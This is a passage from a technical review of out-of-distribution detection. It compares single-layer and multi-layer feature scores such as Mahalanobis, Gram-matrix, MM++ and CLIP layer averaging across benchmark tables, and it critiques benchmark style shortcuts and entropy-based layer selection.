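| Layer 7 | 81.0% | 63.8% | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| Layer 15 | 94.0% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Layer 23 | 93.5% | 79.8% | 71.4% | 76.3% |
| Layer 31 | 82.3% | 84.8% | 67.4% | 78.7% |
| Projector | 79.4% | 85.6% | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Layers 7 and 15 | 91.8% | 68.5% | 70.1% | 72.7% |
| All five | 87.6% | 81.3% | 67.4% | 79.9% |

With PatchCore, the best layer moved from 15 to 23 when the faults became more logical, as the usual account predicts. But changing the score had a bigger effect than changing the faults. On the same MVTec AD faults, PatchCore did best at layer 15 and reconstruction did best at the projector. Averaging over positions probably explains much of this difference, because it dilutes the local detail that makes the middle layers useful.

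A single layer beat every combination in three of the four columns. The exception was reconstruction on LOCO, where all five layers combined beat the best single layer by 1.2 points. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that combining layers can make the distribution of normal images more complicated and so harder to model. Joining vectors also brings in irrelevant variation from every layer, which can hide a difference that is clear in one. Since the experimenters identified the best features from the test results, small leads such as the one on LOCO mean little.

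The surveillance videos also gave mixed results. On UBnormal, which has 29 scenes with varied activities, late layers of the language model did best when training used only normal footage, but the highest AUROC was just 60.1%. On UCSD Ped2, a single scene with obvious intruders such as bicycles, all the visual layers together reached 96.5% and layer 31 alone reached 96.1%.

### Style shortcuts in benchmarks

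If different layers detect different kinds of unknown, the choice of unknown images can determine which layer performs best. This matters most when the unknown images come from another dataset. MNIST digits are white on black, for example, while most ImageNet photographs are in colour. A detector that measured only colourfulness would separate the two almost perfectly without any information about classes. A layer can score well on such a test by responding to style, so the result won't show whether its features can separate an unknown class from a similar known one, such as foxes from dogs.

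Karmacharya and colleagues ran their detectors on both kinds of test. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their own method, SAID, averages the sparse-autoencoder scores from several layers.

| Unknown images | Nearest-neighbour on h | Maximum logit | SAID, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.8% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing, in grey) | 97.9% | 86.5% | 99.6% |
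| Textures | 97.4% | 88.4% | 97.6% |
| NINCO | 75.8% | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| SSB-hard | 56.4% | 72.5% | 64.3% |

The nearest-neighbour score was nearly perfect on digits but not far above chance on SSB-hard. SAID beat the maximum logit on the first three sets and lost to it on the last two. Someone who tested only on digits, clothing and textures would conclude that intermediate layers are a clear improvement, and someone who tested only on NINCO and SSB-hard would conclude the opposite. (The nearest-neighbour results show that features from h can benefit from style differences too.)

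Averages over many datasets can hide this dependence. On the ViT-B/16, SAID's average AUROC over eight sets was 92.4%, three points above the ordinary Mahalanobis score. About 87% of that gain came from digits, clothing, textures and chest X-rays. On NINCO and SSB-hard, SAID gained only 0.9 and 1.3 points. There it was level with the relative Mahalanobis score, which corrects each class distance for how unusual the image is overall.

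The Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues introduced, reduces style differences by taking known and unknown classes from the same or closely related collections. For birds, both groups come from one dataset, so their backgrounds, cameras and framing are similar. SSB-hard, its difficult ImageNet test, takes its unknown classes from the larger ImageNet-21K. Colour alone would help little in telling known from unknown classes in either test.

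NINCO's hand-checked images come from several sources, so they may still differ somewhat in style from ImageNet, but they are ordinary photographs and much closer to ImageNet than digits are. An audit found that SSB-hard overlaps with ImageNet. This overlap pulls every detector's AUROC towards 50%, but it doesn't readily explain why the nearest-neighbour score performs so much worse than the maximum logit.

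The evidence for using earlier layers is weaker on these stricter tests. Karmacharya and colleagues compared the layers of their transformer on new objects from NINCO, and the final layer detected them best. Guglielmo and Masana used an oracle to choose a hidden layer. On NINCO and SSB-hard together, that layer did better than ViM on a ResNet-50 but worse on a ViT-B/16.

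## How can several layers be combined, and does it help?

Since no single layer is best for every kind of unknown, researchers have tried using several at once. Some methods compute a score at each layer and add the scores, which requires a weight for each layer. Others join the layers' features into one long vector and compute a single score from it, which requires a statistical model of many more variables.

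Combining layers often helps with far unknowns and with damaged images of known classes. For new classes that resemble the known ones, the gains are small or absent, and some combinations do much worse than h alone.

### Adding distances with learned weights

The best-known early method comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (a different group from the one behind DART). It works as follows:

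1. At the end of each block of the network, average every map to one number.
2. Fit class means and a shared covariance to these averages, separately at each layer.
3. Change the pixels of a new image very slightly, in the direction that raises its Mahalanobis score at that layer, and compute the score M. This helps because the scores of known images tend to rise more.
4. Add up the scores as α₁M₁ + … + α_L M_L, where each α is the weight of one layer.

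The weights come from a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns to tell known from unknown images using the layer scores. It can give a useless layer a weight near zero, but it needs examples of both kinds of image. In the main experiments, these examples came from the same datasets as the test images. To detect house numbers, for example, Lee and colleagues set the weights using other images of house numbers.

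They tested the parts of the method separately on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unknowns.

| Layers | Pixel change | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h only | no | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| h only | yes | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| several | no | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| several | yes | 99.1% | 3.6% |

Using several layers helped a great deal, but changing the pixels helped about as much without using any earlier layer. After the pixel change, adding the other layers raised AUROC by only 0.8 points.

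Lee and colleagues also tried setting the weights with known images altered to fool the network, instead of real unknowns. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the FPR95 on LSUN scenes stayed at 8.6%. With a ResNet, it rose from 9.1% to 43.4% on LSUN scenes and from 8.1% to 58.1% on house numbers. The learned weights can therefore depend heavily on the examples used to set them.

The method did badly in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, which allowed tuning only on unknown classes that don't appear in the test. The table gives the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on h and of its multi-layer version.

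| Known classes | Near, h only | Near, several layers | Far, h only | Far, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 60.4% | 89.7% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7% | 46.3% | 69.4% | 66.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | 61.9% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet | 55.4% | 49.7% | 74.3% | 67.5% |

Adding layers made the score worse in all eight comparisons, and on ImageNet's near unknowns the resulting score was no better than guessing. The choice of test images probably contributed too. Zhang and colleagues left out the shrunken versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet used in many earlier studies, because they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. Early layers are well suited to detecting such artefacts.

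In one medical-image benchmark from *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the same method had an AUROC of 91.8% on near unknowns, compared with 63.2% for the Mahalanobis score on h and 62.7% for ViM. It scored about 99% or more on five of the seven near sets, but only 71.5% and 73.8% on the other two.

However, it also separated ordinary images of known classes from shifted ones, which an open-set system should accept, with an AUROC of 99.2%, compared with 58.6% for h alone. It may therefore be detecting how the images were made as much as what they show.

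### Comparing correlations within each layer

Averaging a map discards the positions of its activations. Suppose a layer has two maps with four positions each. In one image, both maps are (1, 0, 1, 0). In another, the first map is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 1, 0, 1). Each map averages 0.5 in both images, so the averaged features are identical, even though the maps are active at the same positions in the first image and at different positions in the second.

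A Gram matrix keeps this information. It has one entry for every pair of maps, which is the sum of their products over all positions. In the example, the entry for the two maps is 2 for the first image and 0 for the second. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) turns these entries into a detector:

1. Compute the Gram matrix at each layer. Repeat this with the activations raised to higher powers, which gives strong activations more influence.
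2. For each known class, record the smallest and largest value of every entry among the training images that the network assigns to that class.
3. For a new image, measure how far its entries fall outside the ranges of its predicted class, and add these deviations up at each layer.
4. Put the layers on a common scale and add their totals. A large sum means "unknown".

The ranges are computed from training images alone, and the threshold can also be set using images of known classes. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) sets it at the 95th percentile of those images' total deviations.

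According to *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019), the Gram method beat Lee and colleagues' method in most of the Gram method's original experiments, without using unknown images for tuning. The Gram method does less well, according to the same paper, when the unknown images are close to the known ones, as with CIFAR-100 images shown to a CIFAR-10 network.

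The results of Zhang and colleagues support this. On CIFAR-10, the Gram method had an AUROC of 58.7% for near unknowns, compared with 88.0% for the MSP. It did worse than the MSP on near and far unknowns in all four benchmarks, although on ImageNet it did better than the Mahalanobis score computed on h. Gram matrices are often used to describe the texture and style of an image, so they may add little when known and unknown images share a style.

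### Joining activations and fitting a density

Another option is to join the layers before scoring them. In *Opening Deep Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Vendramini, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) average each map in several layers and join the averages into one vector. For each known class, they fit a density model to the vectors of the training images that the network labels correctly. The network classifies a new image as usual, and the image's score is the density of its vector under the model for the chosen class. Their method, GeMOS, extends to several layers the kind of pipeline that Kong and Ramanan had built on h.

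The choice of density model hardly mattered. The AUROC was between 89% and 91% for Gaussian mixtures, PCA and three other models, with CIFAR-100 as the unknowns for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. Mixtures with eight components were among the best, so Vendramini and colleagues used them for their main comparison, on a WideResNet. GeMOS reached 99% in that comparison on resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images. It reached 88% on CIFAR-100, the same as the MSP and slightly below the 90% of ODIN, a refined softmax score.

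The GeMOS experiments did not test the same density model on a single layer, so we can't tell how much the extra layers contributed. GeMOS also depended heavily on the underlying classifier. When accuracy on the known classes dropped by around 5%, detection of unknown classes became severely worse.

*XOOD* (2022) keeps only the extreme activation values from each layer and computes a regularized Mahalanobis distance on them. It requires far less computation than several competing methods.

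### Class prototypes at several stages

*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) keeps the layers separate and weights them equally, so it needs no unknown images to set the weights. It averages each feature map after each of the last three stages and scales the resulting vectors to length 1. A class's prototype at each stage is the mean of its training vectors, again scaled to length 1. For a new image, the method takes the highest cosine similarity to any prototype at each stage and averages the three values.

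The table compares the method's AUROC with that of the MSP.

| Network | Known classes | Unknown images | MSP | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 87.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.6% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 72.9% | 95.5% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.8% | 88.3% |
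| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.5% | 98.7% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 67.6% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.8% | 96.3% |

The method did much better than the MSP when the unknowns were house numbers, but worse in three of the four comparisons where they were new objects. Averaging the results for the two kinds of unknown hides this difference.

One of the published averages also does not match the figures behind it. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the paper gives Prototype Fusion an average of 88.9%, but the mean of its two figures, 67.6% and 96.3%, is 82.0%. Three other methods have higher recalculated averages, with ViM at 82.7% and two others at about 84%.

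Gul and colleagues also compared the last three stages with the last one alone, and three stages did better for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This is useful evidence because only the layers change, not the scoring method. But the comparison averages over sets of unknown images, so large gains on digits or textures could again outweigh losses on similar objects.

Their ImageNet results also need some caution, because the baselines may be unusually weak. The energy score on their ResNet-50 averaged 50.3%, no better than guessing, whereas Zhang and colleagues obtained 89.5% with a ResNet-50 on far unknowns. The two tests share only some of their unknown images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

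### What a joint covariance adds

Adding scores ignores how the layers normally vary together. Suppose each of two layers has one feature, both with mean 0 and variance 1 among known images, and the features have a correlation of 0.9, so when one is high, the other nearly always is too. Suppose also that two new images have feature values of (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5).

Adding the squared distances gives 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5 for both images. The joint Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the full covariance matrix:

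d² = (x² − 2 · 0.9xy + y²) / (1 − 0.9²)

This gives about 2.4 for (1.5, 1.5) and 45 for (1.5, −1.5). Neither value in the second image is unusual at its own layer, but the combination is very rare among known images, so only the joint distance detects it.

The joint distance also gives less weight to evidence that appears in both layers. An image at (3, 3) has a summed distance of 18 but a joint distance of 9.5, because the second feature mostly repeats the first. Joint modelling therefore helps when unknown images break the usual relation between layers, but not when they deviate in the same way at both layers.

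### MM++

Hossain and colleagues built MM++ on this idea. It extends the length normalization of Müller and Hein to more than one layer, and chooses the layers from known images only. Hossain and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. At each candidate layer l, scale the feature vectors to length 1. Compute their shared covariance around the class means, and shrink it as in step 6.
2. Divide the eigenvalues of the covariance by their sum, which gives shares λ₁, …, λ_D. Compute the entropy H_l = −(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λ_D ln λ_D).
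3. Divide by the number of features to get the entropy density ρ_l = H_l/D_l, and compute the drop from the layer before, Δ_l = ρ_(l−1) − ρ_l.
4. Keep h, and add the K − 1 earlier layers with the largest positive drops. The standard setting is K = 2, which adds one layer.
5. Join the normalized vectors of the chosen layers into one vector φ, and compute its class means μⱼ and shared covariance S.
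6. Shrink the covariance to S′ = (1 − γ)S + γ(tr(S)/D)I, where D is now the length of φ and I is the identity matrix. A formula by Ledoit and Wolf sets γ from the known images.
7. The score is −minⱼ (φ − μⱼ)ᵀ S′⁻¹ (φ − μⱼ).

Entropy measures how evenly known images scatter over the available directions. With four features and the variance split equally among four directions, the entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the density is 0.35. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 and the density is 0.04. A large drop marks a layer where the network has compressed the variation within classes into fewer directions. Hossain and colleagues expect unknown images to stand out there because they don't fit the compressed pattern.

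They call the density scale-invariant, but it depends on the width of the layer. With D features, the entropy is at most ln D, so the density is at most (ln D)/D, which falls as D grows. In Swin-T, a transformer whose width doubles from 96 to 192 features after the first stage, this maximum falls from 0.048 to 0.027. The criterion would therefore show a large drop there even if the variation were still spread equally across the features. The problem doesn't arise in a plain vision transformer, where all layers have the same width.

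Shrinkage limits the influence of directions in which known images hardly vary. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the image at (1.5, −1.5) lies in a direction with a variance of 0.1. Shrinkage with γ = 0.1 raises this variance to 0.19, which reduces the squared distance from 45 to about 24. Without shrinkage, a tiny random deviation could dominate the score if the variance were nearly zero.

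### Where the improvement comes from

Hossain and colleagues tested the parts of MM++ with a ViT-B/16 and ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. The "unknown" images came from ImageNet-C, so they were corrupted images of known classes.

| Layers | Covariance | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, normalized | ordinary | 74.9% | 73.1% |
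| Chosen by entropy drop, h not required | pseudo-inverse | 73.5% | 83.5% |
| h and one earlier layer | pseudo-inverse | 76.1% | 71.3% |
| h and one earlier layer | shrunk | 84.4% | 53.8% |

Adding a layer raised the AUROC by 1.2 points, and then using shrinkage in the covariance estimate raised it by another 8.3. The table lacks a result for h alone with shrinkage, so it doesn't show whether shrinkage would help as much without the extra layer.

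Two other results suggest that the second layer does matter. In a separate test on the full ImageNet, shrinkage changed the AUROC of h alone by no more than 0.03 points on five sets of unknown images. This held with only 115,000 training images, about as many as ImageNet-LT has. The paper's plots for different values of K show a clear jump from h alone to two layers. Probably neither shrinkage nor the second layer helps much alone, and the second layer becomes useful only with a stable covariance. But the test of shrinkage on h used different unknown images, so this isn't certain.

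Hossain and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They say that the joint covariance can lack an inverse when there are far more features than images per class. However, all classes share one covariance, so the relevant number is the total, and 115,000 images are plenty for the 1,536 features of two layers. A more likely cause is that the two layers are so strongly correlated that some directions have almost no variance.

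In the same table, choosing layers by entropy drop without requiring h to be included gave a lower AUROC than using h alone, even on damaged images.

### New classes or damaged images?

Hossain and colleagues report that MM++ is strongest on "near" unknowns, but they use the word unusually, to mean damaged, redrawn or newly photographed images of known classes. They count the new classes of NINCO, which Zhang and colleagues call near, as far.

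The following table shows the two kinds separately. Each cell gives the AUROC for normalized h alone and then for MM++, with ImageNet-LT as the known data.

| Network | NINCO (new classes) | OpenImage-O (new classes) | ImageNet-C (damaged known classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 90.4% / 91.3% | 95.8% / 96.4% | 74.9% / 84.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 86.6% / 87.0% | 93.1% / 93.4% | 79.3% / 82.5% |
| Swin-T | 85.9% / 85.6% | 93.1% / 92.4% | 79.6% / 86.3% |
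| EVA02-S14 | 88.4% / 82.1% | 96.1% / 87.5% | 75.2% / 89.3% |

Adding the second layer made all four networks better at detecting damage. At detecting new classes, two networks improved by less than a point, Swin-T got slightly worse, and EVA02-S14, a small vision transformer, got clearly worse.

In a larger comparison of 33 networks, MM++ had a higher AUROC than normalized h on 22 and averaged 76.0% against 73.5%. This comparison includes only shifted images of known classes, so it doesn't test detection of unknown classes. Most of the DeiT3 transformers gained nothing from MM++. Hossain and colleagues suggest that strong augmentation in training makes the layers of these networks too similar to add much to one another.

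Results on the full ImageNet are more favourable. With a ViT-B/16, MM++ averaged an AUROC of 92.2% over five sets of unknown images, compared with 89.8% for normalized h. About two thirds of that gain came from the texture images, where AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.0%.

Joint modelling isn't clearly better than adding scores either. X-Mahalanobis (2025) adds the Mahalanobis distances from all 12 layers of a vision transformer, with weights based on each layer's variance. With ViT-B/16 and ImageNet-LT, it reached 95.0% on NINCO and 98.2% on OpenImage-O, well above MM++. But X-Mahalanobis also fine-tunes the classifier on the known classes, so the comparison doesn't show which way of combining layers is better.

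### Text classifiers

The best results for combining layers come from text. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* covers transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on tasks with 2 to 150 classes in four languages. The experiments use more than 180 pairs of known and unknown datasets.

Each layer gives a text one familiarity score. The simplest way to combine these scores is to average them. Alternatively, one can use the scores as features, fit an anomaly detector to those of the training texts, and run it on those of each new text. This can detect an unusual pattern across layers without joining the layers' original features.

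One such detector is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a point from the rest. Unusual points need fewer splits. Another is integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth, which projects the data onto many random directions and checks how close a point lies to the edge of the training data in each. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Average of layers | Isolation forest | IRW depth |
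|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92% | 74% | 94% | 81% |
| Cosine similarity | 92% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| IRW depth | 66% | 84% | 89% | 82% |

Averaging the Mahalanobis scores was much worse than using the last layer. This may be partly because a squared Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, so one badly modelled layer can dominate the average, while a cosine always lies between −1 and 1.

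The isolation forest beat the last layer with all three scores. IRW depth applied to cosine similarities did best, outperforming an oracle that picked the best single layer. But with the Mahalanobis score, IRW depth did worse than the last layer, so the 99% applies only to one pairing of aggregation method and score, which was identified from the test results.

Guglielmo and Masana tried almost the same approach on images, using a list of energies, and did worse on average than with the logits alone. It isn't clear why text should be different. The unknown texts came from other datasets, including film reviews, news topics and customers' questions to a bank, so they may differ from the known texts in style and vocabulary as well as class, as digits differ from photographs. The high averages don't show how well the method would detect a new kind of bank question among familiar ones.

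### Cost

The network computes its earlier layers anyway, so using them requires no second pass through it. The overhead comes from fitting, storing and evaluating the scores. Hossain and colleagues measured this overhead on a ViT-B/16.

| Method | Layers | Preparation | Features per image | Scoring time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 1 | 16 seconds | 3 KB | 0.0009 ms |
| MM++ | 2 | 55 seconds | 6 KB | 0.0020 ms |
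| X-Mahalanobis | 12 | 29 hours | 36 KB | 0.0464 ms |

Most of the 29 hours goes into fine-tuning, not into combining the layers.

A joint covariance grows with the square of the number of features. For one layer of a ViT-B/16, it has 768² ≈ 590,000 entries and takes 2.4 megabytes. For all 12 layers, it would have 9,216² ≈ 85 million entries and take 340 megabytes, compared with 28 megabytes for 12 separate covariances. Gram matrices can require even more memory. The last stage of a ResNet-18 has 512 maps, which form 131,328 different pairs. Storing a minimum and a maximum for each pair and each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about a gigabyte for that stage and one power.

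### Why more layers can hurt

When scores from several layers are added, a layer that doesn't separate known from unknown images still adds random variation to the total. Suppose 12 layers each give a score with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown images score 3 lower than known images on average at one layer but the same at the others. That layer alone has an AUROC of 98%. If the scores are independent, adding all 12 with equal weights lowers the AUROC to 73%.

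Adding the layers' scores works well when each layer contributes a little independent evidence. If unknown images score one standard deviation lower at each of 12 layers, and the layers' scores are independent, a single layer has an AUROC of 76% and the sum has one of 99%. But the scores of neighbouring layers are usually correlated. If the correlation between all the layers is 0.9, the sum reaches only 77%.

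Joining features has a similar drawback, as Hashimoto and colleagues found with product images. On the ViT-B/16, MM++ did worse with three layers than with two. Hossain and colleagues think this happened because the third layer mostly repeated what the other two contained and added noise.

Adding an early layer can also make a detector more sensitive to image damage, which open-set recognition should ignore. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary known images, normalized h on EVA02-S14 rejected 34% of the damaged images of known classes, while MM++, which adds an early layer, rejected 57%. At the same threshold, MM++ also wrongly accepted more of the new objects from NINCO, 73% compared with 50% for normalized h.

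## Can a layer be chosen without examples of the unknown classes?

The best layer is the one with the highest AUROC, but calculating AUROC requires images from both known and unknown classes, and an operator has only images from known classes.

Suppose the known classes are red squares and blue circles, and one layer records only colour while another records only shape. The colour layer is better if the unknowns are green squares, and the shape layer is better if they are red triangles. The known images are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only them picks the same layer in both and must be wrong in one of them.

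The oracle that Guglielmo and Masana used avoids this problem by using the unknown test images. Without those images, every method depends on some assumption about the unknowns. Engineers can use outliers from another source, treat some known classes as unknown, or rely on a statistic of the known images that tends to correlate with good detection.

### Outliers from another source

Kong and Ramanan chose OpenGAN's checkpoints with a validation set of real outliers, and an engineer could choose a layer the same way. The result then depends on which outliers are available. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading scores on different outlier sets from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. A score's FPR95 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the scores could change.

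All these scores come from a single layer, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the choice of layer would vary. That choice could easily vary as much as the scores do, because different layers work best for different kinds of unknown.

### Holding out known classes

Mondal and colleagues propose a method that needs no outside images:

1. Pick M of the known classes at random and train a new copy of the network without them.
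2. Treat the M classes as unknown and measure how well each setting of the score detects them.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and keep the setting with the best average AUROC.
4. Use that setting on the original network, which knows all the classes.

They also choose M from the data. If M is too small, the held-out classes represent possible unknowns poorly, and if it is too large, the new networks differ too much from the original. For CIFAR-10, they tried five values of M with ten random choices each, so they trained 50 networks.

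The table compares the AUROC of this method with that of tuning on the benchmark's own outliers, for ImageNet and a ResNet-50. ReAct and nearest-neighbour each have one setting to tune, VRA has three and PLF has seven.

| Score | Near, benchmark outliers | Near, held-out classes | Far, benchmark outliers | Far, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 77.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 71.1% | 71.5% | 90.2% | 89.9% |
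| VRA | 77.8% | 75.3% | 94.9% | 91.9% |
| PLF | 76.8% | 78.1% | 95.3% | 91.9% |

Mondal and colleagues call the two methods generally comparable, but their results differ between near and far unknowns. Across five scores on ImageNet and ImageNet-200, tuning on held-out classes gave a slightly higher AUROC for near unknowns than tuning on the benchmark's outliers in eight of ten comparisons. For far unknowns it gave a lower AUROC in all ten, by 1.7 points on average. This makes sense, since held-out classes come from the same collection as the known ones and so resemble near unknowns. Part of the gap on far unknowns may also arise because the benchmark's tuning outliers come from OpenImage-O, which supplies one of the far test sets.

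Tuning on random noise images takes less effort than tuning on held-out classes, but it can fail badly. When Mondal and colleagues tuned PLF for a CIFAR-100 network, its AUROC on handwritten digits was 51.8% after tuning on noise and 78.7% after tuning on held-out classes.

### Averaging CLIP's layers

The remaining option is to choose the layer using a statistic computed on images of the known classes. MM++ uses the entropy of the features at each layer. Meza De la Jara and colleagues instead use the entropy of the scores, in a rule they developed for CLIP.

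CLIP can classify images without further training. An engineer writes a caption for each known class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP converts the captions into vectors t₁, …, t_K and the image into a vector v. The probability of class j is

pⱼ = exp(cos(v, tⱼ)/τ) / (exp(cos(v, t₁)/τ) + … + exp(cos(v, t_K)/τ))

where the constant τ, called the temperature, controls how sharply the probabilities differ. The largest pⱼ serves as the familiarity score. This is maximum concept matching (MCM), CLIP's counterpart to the MSP. For an earlier layer, Meza De la Jara and colleagues pass that layer's output through CLIP's final projection and compute the same score.

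They tested seven families of models and found that the final layer is usually the best single one. The families were CLIP, SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder, which learn from captions; DINOv2, MAE and MoCo v3, which learn from images without labels; and supervised vision transformers. Isolated exceptions included some early layers of a CLIP ResNet-50 and the third layer of DINOv2, which had a lower FPR95 than the final layer.

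They then averaged the scores of several layers, trying every combination that included the final one. The known images came from ImageNet, and the unknown ones came from iNaturalist, a set of textures, and two scene collections, SUN and Places.

| Model | Effect of averaging layers on FPR95 |
|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller versions | consistent improvement |
| MoCo v3, MAE | moderate improvement |
| SigLIP 2, DINOv2 | improvement, but less reliable |
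| Supervised vision transformers | hardly any change |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, Perception Encoder | worse when many layers are averaged |

The largest gains came from combining three to six layers. The paper includes a proposition that, under certain conditions, the average score separates known from unknown images by a wider mean gap than any single layer does. This can't be right, because an average of several gaps is never larger than the largest of them. In a later paper from largely the same group, De la Jara and colleagues give the correct condition, which is that adding a layer widens the mean gap exactly when its own gap exceeds the current average. Even when averaging doesn't widen the gap, it can improve detection by reducing random variation in the scores.

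### Choosing the subset with the lowest entropy

The rule for choosing a combination uses known images without their labels:

1. Compute the MCM score of every known image at every layer.
2. List the subsets that contain the final layer and at most four others. A model with 12 layers has 562 of them.
3. For each subset, average its layers' scores for each image, and sort the averages into a histogram.
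4. Compute the entropy H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_B log p_B), where p_b is the share of images in bin b and B is the number of bins.
5. Keep the subset with the lowest entropy.

The entropy is low when most images fall into a few bins, so the rule tends to select subsets that give known images similar scores. The hope is that unknown images will then score outside that narrow range. The search takes about 50 seconds on one graphics card.

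The table shows FPR95 with ImageNet as the known data. Lower is better.

| Unknown images | ViT-B/16, final layer | ViT-B/16, chosen subset | ViT-B/32, final layer | ViT-B/32, chosen subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.67% | 15.98% | 33.85% | 12.02% |
| SUN | 37.41% | 45.58% | 40.99% | 28.98% |
| Places | 43.67% | 35.71% | 46.71% | 35.69% |
| Textures | 57.34% | 25.51% | 60.90% | 39.36% |
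| Average | 42.27% | 30.70% | 45.61% | 29.01% |

The averages improved a great deal, but on ViT-B/16 the chosen subset accepted eight percentage points more of the SUN images than the final layer did. Results on Places improved even though both datasets contain scenes, so even an operator who expected scenes couldn't have predicted the effect. With the maximum logit in place of MCM, the same model did worse on both datasets. The gains also depend on the model. For the larger ViT-L/14, the average fell only from 37.16% to 37.09%.

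Much of the improvement comes simply from averaging layers. Meza De la Jara and colleagues report that random subsets of layers did about as well on average as subsets chosen by entropy, but their results varied much more. De la Jara and colleagues later found that a random subset beat the final layer more than 60% of the time for most subset sizes on ViT-B/16, and more than 90% of the time for larger subsets on ViT-B/32. The entropy rule may therefore help more by avoiding bad subsets than by finding exceptionally good ones.

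### Can a useless score win?

A layer that gives every image the same score puts all known images in one bin, so its entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. But its AUROC is only 50%. Meza De la Jara and colleagues don't state a safeguard against this, such as a minimum spread of scores.

Requiring the final layer in every subset protects the rule against constant layers. Suppose the other four layers in a subset all give constant scores. If S is the final layer's score, the average is S/5 plus a constant, which ranks images exactly as S does. Constant layers therefore can't make detection worse, though choosing them can miss a chance to improve on the final layer.

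Whether the rule would select such a subset depends on the bins. With 1,000 classes and the experiments' temperature of 1, no MCM score can exceed 0.0074, so even 128 equal bins between 0 and 1 would put every image in the first bin, and all subsets would tie at zero. The bins must therefore cover a narrower range. If they run from each subset's own lowest score to its highest, dividing S by 5 doesn't change the histogram, and constant layers bring no advantage. If all subsets share the same bins, constant layers narrow the distribution, and a subset that includes them can be selected.

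Setting the bins from each subset's own range has a different weakness. If one image in 1,000 scores far above the rest, the bins widen to include it, and the other 999 may all fall into one bin. The entropy then drops to 0.008, however much those 999 scores differ.

The final layer also does not protect against a layer whose scores are steady for known images but higher for unknown ones. Such a layer can look ideal on known images but push unknown images over the threshold. The result on SUN confirms that a low-entropy subset can make detection worse.

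### Several histograms instead of one

*Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo et al., 2026) applies the rule to two versions of CLIP trained on medical images, UniMedCLIP and BioMedCLIP. No fixed depth suited all kinds of medical image. In UniMedCLIP, early layers were best for tissue slides and middle layers for brain scans.

Rai and colleagues also found that the subset chosen by entropy can depend on the number of bins. On brain scans, with fewer than 1,000 known images, changing the number of bins lowered the AUROC by up to 19.3 points. With so few images, many bins contain only a handful, so chance has a large effect on the entropy. They therefore compute the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and choose the subset with the lowest average.

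The table compares AUROC for the final layer, the original rule with 16 bins, and the average over five histograms. For slides, the near unknowns come from other cancers, species and scanners. For brain MRI, they are CT scans.

| Model | Known images | Unknowns | Final layer | One histogram | Five histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP | slides | near | 50.5% | 29.1% | 54.6% |
| UniMedCLIP | slides | far | 84.3% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
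| UniMedCLIP | brain MRI | near | 55.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| UniMedCLIP | brain MRI | far | 8.6% | 97.7% | 99.2% |
| BioMedCLIP | slides | near | 52.7% | 32.1% | 36.4% |
| BioMedCLIP | slides | far | 46.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| BioMedCLIP | brain MRI | near | 90.4% | 50.0% | 97.3% |
| BioMedCLIP | brain MRI | far | 49.0% | 60.7% | 100.0% |

Using five histograms prevented some serious failures, most clearly for BioMedCLIP on brain scans. But neither rule was useful on the near slides. With BioMedCLIP, both chose layers that usually scored unknown slides as more familiar than known ones, which is worse than the final layer's near-chance result. Averaging also doesn't help with constant scores, because their entropy is zero for any number of bins.

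### Choosing layers for each image

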